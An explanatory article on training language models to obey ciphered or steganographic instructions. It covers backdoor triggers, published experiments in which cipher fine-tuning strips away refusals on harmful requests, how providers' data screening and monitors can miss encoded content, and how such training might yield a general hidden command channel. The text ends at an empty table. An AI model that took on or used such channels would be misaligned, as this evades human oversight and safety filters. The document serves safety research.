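# Models trained to obey encrypted or ciphered instructions

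## Fine-tuning, backdoors and ciphers

Companies train large language models on enormous amounts of text, then train them further to follow some instructions and refuse others. Further training can also teach a model a private encoding, a way of writing that only a few people know. The model will then follow instructions those people write in the encoding, while anyone else reading the exchange sees either gibberish or harmless-looking prose that hides a message. This kind of training, called ciphered fine-tuning, combines two older subjects, backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in a model) and ciphers (which people have used to hide messages since antiquity).

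### How a model reads, and what training changes

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines tokens as words or parts of words. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each of which has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each number with an embedding, a long list of values that represents the token's meaning, and passes the embeddings through the layers of a neural network. The network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

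Common English words mostly get one token each, while rarer strings break into pieces. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example of "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer of a small open model, with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Scrambled text splits into short fragments, at worst single letters, because hardly any long tokens match it. Most classical ciphers work letter by letter, but the model has learned nearly everything it knows from larger units. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, give this mismatch as one reason language models struggle with encrypted text.

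What the network does with its tokens depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion of these adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model guesses the next token over and over in a vast body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for that Llama model), and after its errors the training software nudges the weights so that the right token becomes likelier. Fine-tuning continues the process on a far smaller set of examples, which someone has chosen for the behaviour they want. Khilar puts its effect in one line. If W is a matrix of weights in the fine-tuned model and W_ref is the same matrix in the model it came from, then

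ΔW = W − W_ref

is exactly what fine-tuning did to that matrix. A code that a model has learned this way has nowhere else to be. There is no codebook file to find on the server, only changed numbers among billions of others.

Models can learn from examples in a prompt, but prompting doesn't change their weights, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that what a model learns this way is lost by the next conversation. A person could explain a code to the model in each new conversation, but any monitor could then read the explanation in the prompt. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so a model trained to use the code no longer needs the explanation.

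Customers can fine-tune many commercial models without having access to the weights. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired outputs through an API (an interface to the provider's computers) and sets a few options, such as the number of passes over the data. The provider then trains and runs the model. Providers also screen the uploaded data with classifiers and reject datasets that contain too much harmful content. They can see every example but may not know what each one means.

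Refusal also comes from fine-tuning. A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. When users asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a similar request about gravity. Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses, and developers include refusals among those responses. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the prompt is a question about how to obtain someone's social security number, and the response is a refusal with a reason. A later stage, preference alignment, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In one pair, a parent who wants to go to the cinema asks the model to impersonate them in a chat with a daughter who is home alone. The preferred answer declines and suggests a babysitter, while the other cheerfully asks for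 the girl's name. Training makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable.

A model's tendency to refuse is learned and stored in the same weights as its other abilities, such as French and arithmetic. Developers rely on this tendency to generalise from the training examples to similar requests. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* notes that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, because the training optimises the new task and does nothing explicit to protect the old behaviour.

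### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that appears only when a particular input is present. That input is called the trigger, and the behaviour it activates is the payload. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines this formally. The attacker chooses a trigger t and a function g that combines t with an ordinary prompt x to produce a poisoned prompt g(x, t). The training set pairs clean prompts with normal responses and poisoned prompts with the response the attacker wants. If training succeeds, the model responds normally to x and gives the attacker's response to g(x, t). Normal behaviour on clean prompts is part of the design, because people would quickly notice a model that misbehaved on every prompt.

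*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of open French and English models with a harmless backdoor, planted so that other researchers could study it. The trigger is a sequence of three Latin words, after which a model that has been writing in English continues in French. The training data, which ran to trillions of tokens, had 25,600 texts that make this switch scattered through it, and each appeared once. In tests on 1,000 web documents from outside the training data, the trigger made the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, switch to French in 91.2% of cases and the largest, with 24 billion, in 99.3%. A separate Latin trigger for German worked about as well. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also uses a switch from English to German, partly because experimenters can measure it during pretraining without any fine-tuning.

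Gaperon acquired its backdoor in pretraining, but fine-tuning can also plant one. Khilar did this in several small models and measured each one's attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the payload, and it is close to 1.00 when the backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly. It was about 0.88 for these models, and a stealthy backdoor doesn't change it. An owner who tests such a model on ordinary questions would find the trigger only by guessing the phrase.

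A backdoor like Gaperon's carries very little information. Someone who knows the three Latin words can only make the model switch to French. To get Italian, they would have to retrain the model with a new trigger. Ciphers are of interest because, like a written language, they can combine a few dozen symbols into any sentence, including ones nobody has written before.

### Plaintext, ciphertext and key

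Take the instruction "book a room for Tuesday". In this ordinary form it is the plaintext. A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a fixed table, and the part of the table that this instruction needs might look like this:

| Plaintext letter | a | b | d | e | f | k | m | o | r | s | t | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext letter | q | m | x | h | t | z | c | j | w | b | n | g | p |

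Applied letter by letter, with the spaces left in place, the table turns "book" into "mjjz" and the whole instruction into

mjjz q wjjc tjw nghbxqp

which is the ciphertext. The table is the key: whoever has it can run the substitution backwards and recover the booking. A full table covers all 26 letters, and there are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 of them, about 4 × 10²⁶, though that number flatters the cipher, since the doubled letters of "book" and "room" are still doubled in the ciphertext and codebreakers have long known how to use such traces.

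An encoding without a key hides a message only from people who do not recognise the encoding. ASCII, a public standard, represents the letters of "book" as the numbers 98, 111, 111 and 107, and anyone can look the numbers up. Morse code is also an encoding without a key. A cipher needs a key, but some ciphers have so few possible keys that the key adds little protection. The Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet (three places turn "book" into "errn"), and a reader can try every possible shift in a few minutes. Atbash, which swaps a with z, b with y and so on, is called a cipher, but it has only one substitution table, so it protects a message no better than Morse code does.

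Steganography hides the fact that there is a message. For example, the first letters of the words in the shopping note "Bring olives or kale" spell "book", but a reader with no reason to look for this will see only a shopping note. A cipher hides the meaning of a message but not its presence. Someone monitoring a model could block text that looks like "mjjz q wjjc", but would have no obvious reason to block the shopping note. A sender can also combine the two methods by enciphering an instruction and then hiding the ciphertext in innocent prose. In ciphered fine-tuning, a private encoding can be a cipher, a steganographic scheme or both.

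### Encodings that need no teaching

Models can already read some encodings because their pretraining data includes web pages with Morse code, Caesar ciphers and explanations of both. Maskey and colleagues enciphered 501 short texts in nine ways and asked seven models to recover the originals. The table shows the share of texts that two of the stronger models, both from 2024, recovered exactly without worked examples.

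| Scheme | Possible keys | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher, shift of three | 26 | 98% | 66% |
| Morse code | 1 | 96% | 81% |
| Atbash | 1 | 92% | 12% |
| Bacon's code (five letters, each A or B, for every letter) | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Vigenère cipher (a keyword sets a different shift for each position) | 26 to the power of the keyword's length | 1% | 1% |
| AES, a modern standard | 2¹²⁸ | 0% | 0% |

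Both models scored zero on Bacon's code. Secrecy cannot explain the failure, because the code has no key and a person with the published table could decode it in minutes. Maskey and colleagues conclude that these models can read schemes that appear often in pretraining text but do not generalise to arbitrary substitutions.

This finding is out of date for today's models. *CryptanalysisBench* (July 2026) tested five newer models as agents on breaking cryptographic schemes, and counted a success when a model produced a working attack in at least one of two runs. On the first tier of tasks, success rates ranged from 65.3% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 to 85.7% for Claude Mythos 5. On the second tier, which used the schemes at full strength, no model exceeded 9%.

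An agent can break a cipher by working through it as a puzzle, but a model using a private channel has to read ciphertext such as "mjjz q wjjc" much as it reads English, without being told the key, and perhaps reply in the same cipher. Prompting does not reliably produce this fluency. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes an attempt to get four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, to reason in ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13 that is common on the internet. The prompt included the letter table and a worked example, but none of the four could write legible ROT13, even when asked only for the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku could, but the researchers needed a model whose weights they could inspect, so they taught the skill by fine-tuning.

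GPT-5.1, a stronger model, has also failed on an unfamiliar cipher. In a test from *Rashid* (2026), it could not undo a letter-for-letter cipher applied to a language that the prompt did not identify, even with the necessary steps written out. That task is harder than reading enciphered English, and later models may well do better. The number of encodings that models can read without being taught is probably growing. But pretraining data cannot include a new, randomly generated cipher table that has never been shared, so a model can read that cipher on sight only if someone teaches it.

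Whether someone could train a model to obey encoded instructions, and for what purpose, became a prominent question in June 2024. That month, Halawi and colleagues reported in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* that fine-tuning had taught GPT-4 to act on encoded harmful requests, and that standard checks on the training data and the finished model did not detect this.

Such training may create a command channel, a hidden route by which someone can send a model many different instructions, including ones that never came up in training. Or it may produce only a backdoor with an elaborate trigger, in which anything that looks like ciphertext sets off the same fixed response, much as three Latin words set off a response in French. Fine-tuning on scrambled letters may also make the model worse at everything else. If its scores fall far enough, the owner will notice, or the channel will be useless for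 any instruction harder than booking a room.

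## How a model learns a private encoding, and why its safety training may not follow

To act on "mjjz q wjjc tjw nghbxqp", a model has to recover "book a room for Tuesday" from the letters, or at least the idea of booking a room. The model already knows about rooms and Tuesdays from pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to connect unfamiliar symbols with meanings it already has, which is much easier than learning a language from scratch.

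### Letters, fragments and meanings

A person with the key needs only a table of 26 letters, but a model has to process the short fragments into which tokenizers split scrambled text. *Broken-Token* (2025) reports that enciphered text also takes many more tokens than ordinary text. Using GPT-4's tokenizer, Maskey and colleagues found that their texts averaged 96 tokens in plain English, 238 in a Caesar cipher and 234 in Atbash, although neither cipher changes the number of letters.

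Hindi seems to fragment more than text in a letter cipher does, though the comparison is rough because the measurements use different tokenizers. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) compares the same content in 111 languages, using the tokenizer of a recent Qwen model. Odia, an Indian language with its own script, takes about ten times as many tokens as English for a similar number of characters, and Hindi takes more than four times as many.

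The irregularity of the fragments is probably a bigger obstacle than their number. In the cipher above, "book" becomes "mjjz", "booked" becomes "mjjzhx" and "rebook" becomes "whmjjz". A person reading the letters can see "mjjz" in all three, but a tokenizer may split each string in a different place, so the model has to learn separately that each set of fragments relates to booking.

With enough exposure in training, a model can learn to read an encoding that splits text into many tokens. Morse code multiplies the token count by 6.9, almost as much as Bacon's code does (7.9), yet models that failed on Bacon could read Morse, which is common in pretraining text. Fine-tuning on ciphered text provides the same kind of exposure for a code that appears nowhere else.

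This practice may teach the model to guess at plausible English rather than to apply a letter table. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, taught ciphers to several models. In one example, Llama3-8B, a small open model, restored an arithmetic puzzle from ciphertext almost word for word but turned the name Kalinda into "Kallique". A letter table works as well on a rare name as on a common word, but a model relying on its sense of what English usually looks like would do well on the common words and get the name wrong. Maskey and colleagues report a similar mistake by GPT-4o mini, which read "patients with hypertension" as "patience with your expectations".

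*ALICE* (2025) offers some evidence about the order in which a network deciphers text. The designers of its cryptogram-solving network decoded the contents of each layer. The earliest layers mostly worked out single letters and short sequences, while whole words appeared in later ones. A general language model may work differently from this specialized network. Gross, Kaya and colleagues note in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis* that little work has explored how general models represent ciphers.

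### Learning a substitution from examples

A model can pick up some of a new cipher without any change to its weights. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this with in-context learning, where the prompt shows the model scrambled texts with their correct answers, then a new scrambled text to answer. Their cipher swaps whole tokens instead of letters, so every "school" might become "apple". This avoids the problem of fragments.

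A model could do fairly well on such a test by using only the words that the cipher leaves alone. Fang and colleagues therefore compared two ways of scrambling. In the reversible version, the cipher c replaces each chosen token with the same substitute every time, and no two tokens share a substitute. An inverse c⁻¹ then exists. If h(x) is the right answer for a plain text x, the right answer for the scrambled text x′ = c(x) is

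h(c⁻¹(x′)),

so the task still has a solution that a model could learn. In the irreversible version, software draws a new random substitute each time a token occurs. "School" may be "apple" in one line and something else in the next, and nothing can undo the scrambling. Both versions scramble the same tokens, so a difference in accuracy has to come from the consistency of the substitution.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate four models were with the reversible version, given 20 solved examples.

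| Dataset and task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Amazon: is a product review positive? | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| HellaSwag: which ending fits? | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande: whom or what does a blank refer to? | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The reversible version scored higher in 13 of the 16 comparisons, usually by a few points. More examples widened the gap on some tasks. For Llama on the Amazon reviews, it grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with fifty. The other two of the six models, an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama and a version with 70 billion parameters, were more accurate overall, but their gaps were about the same size.

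These gaps show that models exploit a consistent substitution, but they are weaker evidence that models decode it. If "love" always becomes "today", a model can learn from the examples that "today" goes with positive reviews without recovering "love". In HellaSwag, a word from the question may recur in the correct ending. The reversible cipher changes both occurrences to the same word, so a model could use the match without decoding it.

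Fang and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens, which feeds a middle layer's activations straight into the model's output step to see which token they already favour. They replaced 30 common words with substitutes and checked, just before each replaced word, whether the model ranked the original or the substitute higher. As the substitutions accumulated, the deeper layers came to rank the substitute higher. This trend did not appear with irreversible scrambling. Fang and colleagues call the evidence promising but weak, and some of it may have a simpler explanation. Language models tend to predict words that a text has already used, and only the reversible cipher repeats the same substitutes.

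Evidence from fine-tuning is stronger. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* applied the logit lens to a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in ROT13. The lens could translate the hidden reasoning from the activations alone, most accurately in the middle-to-late layers, so the model seems to have represented something close to plaintext internally. However, the model may have learned much of ROT13 before fine-tuning, which would not be possible with a private, randomly chosen table.

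### Refusals in plaintext and in cipher

The examples that teach a model to refuse are overwhelmingly in ordinary language, so the model may learn to refuse based on how a harmful request looks as well as what it means. It may then fail to refuse the same request in a cipher it can read, even though encoding doesn't change the request's meaning.

Li and colleagues set out to measure this using encodings they call semantic-preserving transformations, which are rules that change a text's form but keep its meaning. Such a transformation T must meet three conditions. It must be invertible, so that T⁻¹(T(x)) = x for every text x. Its output must look unlike ordinary language or a conventional cipher. And it must be a simple fixed rule, so that a failure can't be blamed on the rule being too hard. This is a working definition, and they tested experimentally whether the meaning survived.

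The main experiments used eight models. Four open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini learned the cipher by fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 mini was fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, with its safety checks. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5.3 Instant learned the cipher from ciphered examples in the prompt. Most experiments used a substitution cipher that replaces each letter with another. Li and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, in both plaintext and cipher. They decoded the ciphered answers, and two other language models scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. An answer counted as harmful compliance only if both scores were 3 or more.

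Before any training, Llama3-8B complied with none of the requests in either form. It couldn't read the ciphertext, so its failure to comply with the encrypted requests isn't evidence of safety. The next table gives the compliance rates after models had learned the cipher. In some runs, a tenth of the teaching examples were harmful, so those runs should be considered separately.

| Model | Learned by | Harmful examples | Complied in plaintext | Complied in cipher |
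|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | fine-tuning | none | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-7B | fine-tuning | none | 17.3% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | prompt | none | 1% | 11% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | prompt | none | 0% | 28% |
| Llama3-8B | fine-tuning | a tenth | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-7B | fine-tuning | a tenth | 18.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuning | a tenth | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | fine-tuning | a tenth | 80.3% | 78.0% |
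| GPT-4.1 mini | fine-tuning | a tenth | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | prompt | a tenth | 2.3% | 43.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | prompt | a tenth | 0% | 12.0% |

The first four rows matter most for safety training. Llama3-8B's ciphered training data contained only harmless questions and tasks, yet the model complied with about 40 of the 100 ciphered requests while refusing nearly all of the same requests in English. During fine-tuning, its ability to do ordinary tasks in cipher rose quickly, and its compliance in cipher rose with it. The 74.3% for GPT-4.1 mini is higher but is weaker evidence of how refusals generalise, because that model was also trained on harmful examples in cipher. Its plaintext rate had also risen, from zero before training.

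Claude 4 Sonnet complied more often after harmless examples (28%) than after a mixture that included harmful ones (12%). With 100 requests, that difference is rather large to be chance. Perhaps the harmful examples made the model more likely to refuse, or the filters around it more likely to block the requests. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with only 1% of ciphered requests and refused 70% in plain English. Two newer versions of Claude, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, returned empty answers with a refusal code. Li and colleagues left them out and attribute the change to filtering by the provider. If so, the filter blocked the conversation before anyone could see whether the model's own refusals carried over into the cipher.

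The pattern held with two other ciphers. Li and colleagues repeated the Llama3-8B experiment, including the harmful tenth of the training data, with one cipher that replaces each letter with a pair of letters and another that uses codes of varying length. Compliance was 73.3% in cipher and 4.7% in plaintext with the first, and 66.7% and 11.0% with the second.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the 100 harmful requests as harmless ones of the same form, so that an article on trafficking endangered species became an article on protecting them. Switching from plaintext to cipher lowered four fine-tuned models' compliance with the harmless requests by only 0.7 to 4.4 points, but raised their compliance with the harmful ones by 51 to 64 points. The rise therefore does not come from comparing different kinds of question.

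With a sample of only 100 requests, the exact rates are quite uncertain. For a rate near 40%, sampling error alone is about ten points either way. Most of the figures are averages of three runs, but the runs used the same 100 requests, so averaging doesn't show whether those requests are typical. Li and colleagues enlarged the set to 300 for three models, and the gaps changed by no more than about two and a half points. The added requests were rewordings of the original 100, though, so this is a weaker check than 200 new requests would have been. Still, sampling error could not plausibly account for a gap of 39 points.

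Another doubt is how useful the ciphered answers would be to someone with bad intentions, because the compliance rate mainly measures how often the model goes along with a request. A human annotator agreed with the automatic labels on at least 93% of GPT-4.1 mini's ciphered answers, so the labels seem reliable. But some of the answers that Li and colleagues print as examples of compliance are vague, repetitive or garbled. When they sorted the ciphered answers of Llama3-8B after harmless training, 41% complied, 10% refused and 49% were unclear.

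The gap also shrinks in longer conversations. On Red Queen, a test that spreads the harmful request over three turns, Llama3-8B complied in 12.7% of plaintext cases and 15.3% of ciphered ones after harmless training.

### The Mistral exception

Mistral-7B is the only model in the main results whose compliance with harmful requests did not rise in cipher. It complied with 80.3% of them in plaintext and 78.0% in cipher. Because it refused so few in plaintext, its result is not evidence for or against the general pattern.

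It is unclear whether the 80.3% was measured before or after fine-tuning. The main results list it with the figures for fine-tuned models, but an appendix describes it as the rate before fine-tuning. If the appendix is right, Mistral had weak safety training to begin with. If the main results are right, fine-tuning may have destroyed Mistral's refusals in English, and it could have had a similar but smaller effect on the other models.

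Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. How much it does so depends partly on the choice of examples, according to earlier work that *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews. But the loss of safety in Llama3-8B seems specific to the cipher, because its compliance in plaintext was low, and a general loss should show up in English as well. Li and colleagues tested this directly by adding examples of refusals to Llama3-8B's training, in plaintext for one version and in cipher for another. The plaintext refusals hardly changed its compliance in cipher, which went from 40.3% to 38.3%. The ciphered refusals reduced it to 8.3%, with no loss on ordinary tasks.

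So a model can learn to refuse in a cipher if it is trained on examples of refusals in that cipher. This is of limited help to a company whose customer has trained a model on a private cipher, because the company would need the key to write the examples.

The test leaves another possibility open. Every ciphered example in the harmless training set came with a helpful answer, so the model may have learned, along with the cipher, that ciphered messages always get one. It would then still refuse harmful requests in plaintext but not in cipher, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found. A useful control would be to train a model on harmless requests in a readable but distinctive format, such as all capitals. If its refusals disappeared in that format too, the problem would lie more in the one-sided examples than in the encoding.

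### Flattery and stereotypes

Li and colleagues also studied two habits besides refusal that developers try to train into models. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, again with harmful examples making up a tenth of the training data. One habit was resistance to sycophancy, the tendency to side with whatever opinion the user has expressed. The other was fairness when evidence is missing. In a typical question, a janitor and a professor meet, and the model has to say which of them did better in high school. The text doesn't give the answer, so the model should respond that it is undetermined.

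| | Sycophantic answers, plaintext | Sycophantic answers, cipher | Stereotyped answers, plaintext | Stereotyped answers, cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 68.7% | 2.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.0% | 70.3% | 7.3% | 28.7% |

All four rates rose in cipher, which suggests that the problem extends beyond refusals. A filter that misses dangerous words would not easily explain the result on the janitor and professor question, because the question contains no such words.

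But these results are harder to interpret than the refusal rates. A model has to read carefully to notice that a text leaves a question open, so one that reads a cipher slightly less well might guess more often. Some of those guesses would match the stereotype by chance, and the published rate counts only stereotyped answers, so it can't distinguish prejudice from guessing. A model that understands the text poorly might also rely on the user's stated opinion because it is the easiest thing in the prompt to find.

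### Damaged ciphertext

If compliance with a ciphered request depends on understanding it, damaging the ciphertext should reduce compliance. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting characters. The table shows compliance with harmful ciphered requests at different error rates.

| Error rate | Characters deleted | Characters replaced | Characters inserted |
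|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64.3% | 64.0% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 54.3% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 29.7% | 60.7% |
| 30% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 45.0% |
| 40% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 36.0% |

Deletions and replacements had the expected effect. As the text became unreadable, scores on ordinary tasks and compliance collapsed together. The model continued to refuse in plaintext.

At an insertion error rate of 30%, the model could answer almost none of the ciphered test questions, yet it complied with 45% of the harmful requests. To check whether the judges had mistaken gibberish for compliance, Li and colleagues had people read the answers. Of these answers, 44% were at least partly relevant to the request, compared with 40% for harmless requests of the same form.

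Their explanation is that the two kinds of test need different amounts of detail. A model has to read an arithmetic problem exactly to get the number right, but it can start writing an article on a topic once it has the gist. Inserting characters keeps all the original ones in order, so the gist survives, whereas deletion and replacement destroy part of the message. The explanation fits the human readings. It also implies that test scores are an unreliable way to judge whether a model understands a cipher, since a model can fail every exam question in an encoding and still follow instructions in it.

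### Internal translation or a shallow mapping

Li and colleagues describe two ways a fine-tuned model might handle a cipher. It might translate internally, with some layers turning the ciphertext into roughly the representation the plaintext would have produced and the rest of the network working as usual. Or it might learn a shallower mapping from patterns in the ciphertext to suitable responses, which is only weakly connected to the parts of the network that produce refusals.

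Performance on ordinary tasks suggests that models translate the cipher internally. Several answered questions nearly as well in cipher as in plaintext, and it is difficult to see how they could without using the knowledge they had acquired in English. Their failure to refuse harmful requests in cipher points to the shallow mapping instead, because a complete translation should trigger refusals. A model can also have some success with a cipher without decoding it. *Rashid* attributes whatever success a model had with enciphered languages to learning them as languages in their own right, since the model could not restore the original text.

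Li and colleagues trained versions of Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B, on harmless examples only, to write out every ciphered request in plain English before answering. This restored most of the models' refusals. Llama's compliance with harmful ciphered requests fell from 40.3% to 14.3%, and Gemma's fell from 49.3% to 20.7%, not far above its plaintext rate of 17.7%. For these models, reading a cipher silently isn't equivalent to writing out the translation.

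Fine-tuning had added a small set of adjustments to each of Llama3-8B's 32 layers, and Li and colleagues then switched these off in groups. Without the adjustments in the first eight layers, the share of ciphered questions that the model could restore to English fell from 85.3% to 2.3%, while its performance in plaintext held up. Without those in the last eight, it could still restore 74.3% but answered fewer questions correctly. Decoding in early layers and using the result in later ones is what we would expect if the model translates internally, and ALICE's designers found a similar order.

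They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in plaintext. In layers 16 to 20 the probes scored about 99%, where 50% is guessing. On ciphered requests, the same probes scored about 80% in those layers and only 50% in the first eight. So the model represents the harmfulness of a ciphered request in something like the usual way, but later and less distinctly. Finally, they recorded activations while the model read a harmful request in English and copied some of them into the same model as it answered the ciphered version. This reduced compliance from 52% to 2% in the model given harmless training, and from 68% to 8% in the model trained with harmful examples.

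The copying experiment shows that the model's refusal mechanism still works when it gets the right input. It can't show how the model normally processes a cipher, because the copied activations already contain the plaintext meaning. The probes' 80% score is too high for a mapping that ignores meaning and too low for a faithful translation. An imprecise translation would produce that score, and so would a shallow mapping that picked up some associations with harm.

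One weakness of the layer tests is that the model's training on ordinary tasks required it to write out the plain English question before answering. The early layers may decode the cipher because of this requirement, and a model trained without it might process the cipher differently. Models that learn a cipher from the prompt may work in yet another way, since their weights don't change. Li and colleagues did train versions of Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B that never wrote out the question, and these complied with harmful requests in cipher at almost the same rates as before (41.3% and 48.7%). Repeating the layer tests and probes on those versions would be a fairer test of whether the models translate internally.

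## From a single trigger to a general command channel

Suppose a model receives "mjjz q wjjc tjw nghbxqp" and books a room for Tuesday. It may have learned to read the cipher, or only to make that booking when it sees that string. One exchange isn't enough to tell which. If the model can read the cipher, anyone with the key can also ask it to cancel the room, move the meeting or write a poem, without further training.

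### Four ways to direct a model

Write f for the model, so that f(x) is its response to a message x. An ordinary backdoor is then a single planted rule. With t for the trigger and p for the payload, the rule is

f(t) = p.

Some triggers are elaborate. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions one made of short strings scattered through a conversation, and another that is the act of fine-tuning the model. These are harder to find than three Latin words, but each still leads to a single payload. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that the attacker also fixes the behaviour during training when the trigger varies between inputs or responds to a topic.

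A trigger table has N triggers, each with its own payload:

f(tᵢ) = pᵢ, for i = 1, 2, …, N.

The Gaperon models switch to French after one Latin phrase and to German after another, so in effect they have a lookup table with two entries. A bigger table would work like a naval signal book, in which each flag stands for a fixed message and a captain can send only the messages listed.

In a trigger with a slot, part of the message can vary, and the payload varies with it. If s is whatever fills the slot,

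f(t, s) = p(s).

For example, a code word followed by a day could make the model book a room for that day. Whoever planted the trigger would not need to list every day if the model learned the pattern.

A command channel has no list of payloads at all. Let E be the private encoding, with its key, and let do(m) be the result of carrying out the instruction m. Then

f(E(m)) = do(m), for any instruction m.

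With a general command channel, the sender chooses the model's action after training. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses the action before training ends, and a model with a standing loyalty to a principal would choose the action itself.

No model carries out every instruction, even in English, so a fairer requirement than "any instruction" is that the model does as well with the ciphered message E(m) as with the plaintext m. Li and colleagues use roughly this standard for ordinary tasks. They decode the reply to E(m) and check whether it scores as well as the reply to m. They compare scores rather than wording because two good answers may be worded differently.

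### How much one message can select

In information theory, a message that picks one of N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so a trigger that is either present or absent carries 1 bit. The Gaperon models have three options (switch to French, switch to German, or no switch), so their triggers carry about 1.6 bits. A choice from a table of 1,000 commands carries about 10 bits, and a slot for the day of the week carries about 2.8.

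For a command channel, the equivalent figure depends on how much information English text contains. The instruction "book a room for Tuesday at noon and ask Maria to bring notes" is 60 characters long, counting spaces. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, and the instruction about 285 bits. English is far more predictable than that, so it carries less information per character. For example, "Tuesda" is almost always followed by "y".

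Around 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon measured this predictability by asking people to guess a text one character at a time. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* gives the resulting range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character and argues from simulations that the true value is 1.1 or less. A larger guessing experiment from 2019, which *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) uses for comparison, put English at about 1.22 bits.

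The same game is now played with language models. A model gives each possible next token a probability P, and the token that actually comes next carries −log₂ P bits of information. A token with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and a near-certain one carries almost none. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) found an average of 2.56 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per token, or about 3.7 bits. At three or four characters per token, that is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character.

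These averages come mostly from long texts, and an instruction is short. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the number of bits needed per character changes with the amount of preceding text. It was within Shannon's range after 100 characters and kept falling for thousands more, as the models picked up the subject and style. The opening characters of a message therefore need the most bits. The kind of text also matters. Poems need more bits per character than web pages, and office instructions may be more formulaic than either. A range of 1 to 1.5 bits per character seems reasonable for a short instruction, which gives 60 to 90 bits for the one about Maria. Enciphering the instruction doesn't change this figure, because a reversible encoding preserves information.

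| Design | Rule | Harmless example | One message can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trigger | f(t) = p | A code word books the usual room | 1 bit |
| Trigger table | f(tᵢ) = pᵢ | Each of 1,000 code words has its own task | about 10 bits |
| Trigger with a slot | f(t, s) = p(s) | A code word and a day book a room for that day | 2.8 bits for seven days |
| Command channel | f(E(m)) = do(m) | Any enciphered instruction of 60 characters | roughly 60 to 90 bits |

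Each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, so a lookup table would need 1,024 entries to cover every 10-bit message but 2⁶⁰, more than a billion billion, to cover every 60-bit one. Training would have to teach every entry, and Gaperon's developers used 25,600 texts to teach a single trigger. Even if one example per entry were enough, nobody could build a table of that size, so a model that really responds to arbitrary sentences must be doing something other than looking them up.

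The bit count overstates the number of different actions, though, because "book a room" and "reserve a room" are different messages with the same result. A trigger with a wide enough slot could also carry as many bits as a command channel. A model that had learned to forward any enciphered sentence to Maria would handle 60 to 90 bits per message but could only forward. Capacity is therefore enough to distinguish a command channel from a table, but distinguishing it from a trigger with a slot requires testing different kinds of instruction.

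### Tests of generality

If an office assistant had learned a private cipher from a known set of harmless examples, five tests would show how far its obedience extends beyond those examples.

| Test | Ciphered training examples | New ciphered message |
|---|---|---|
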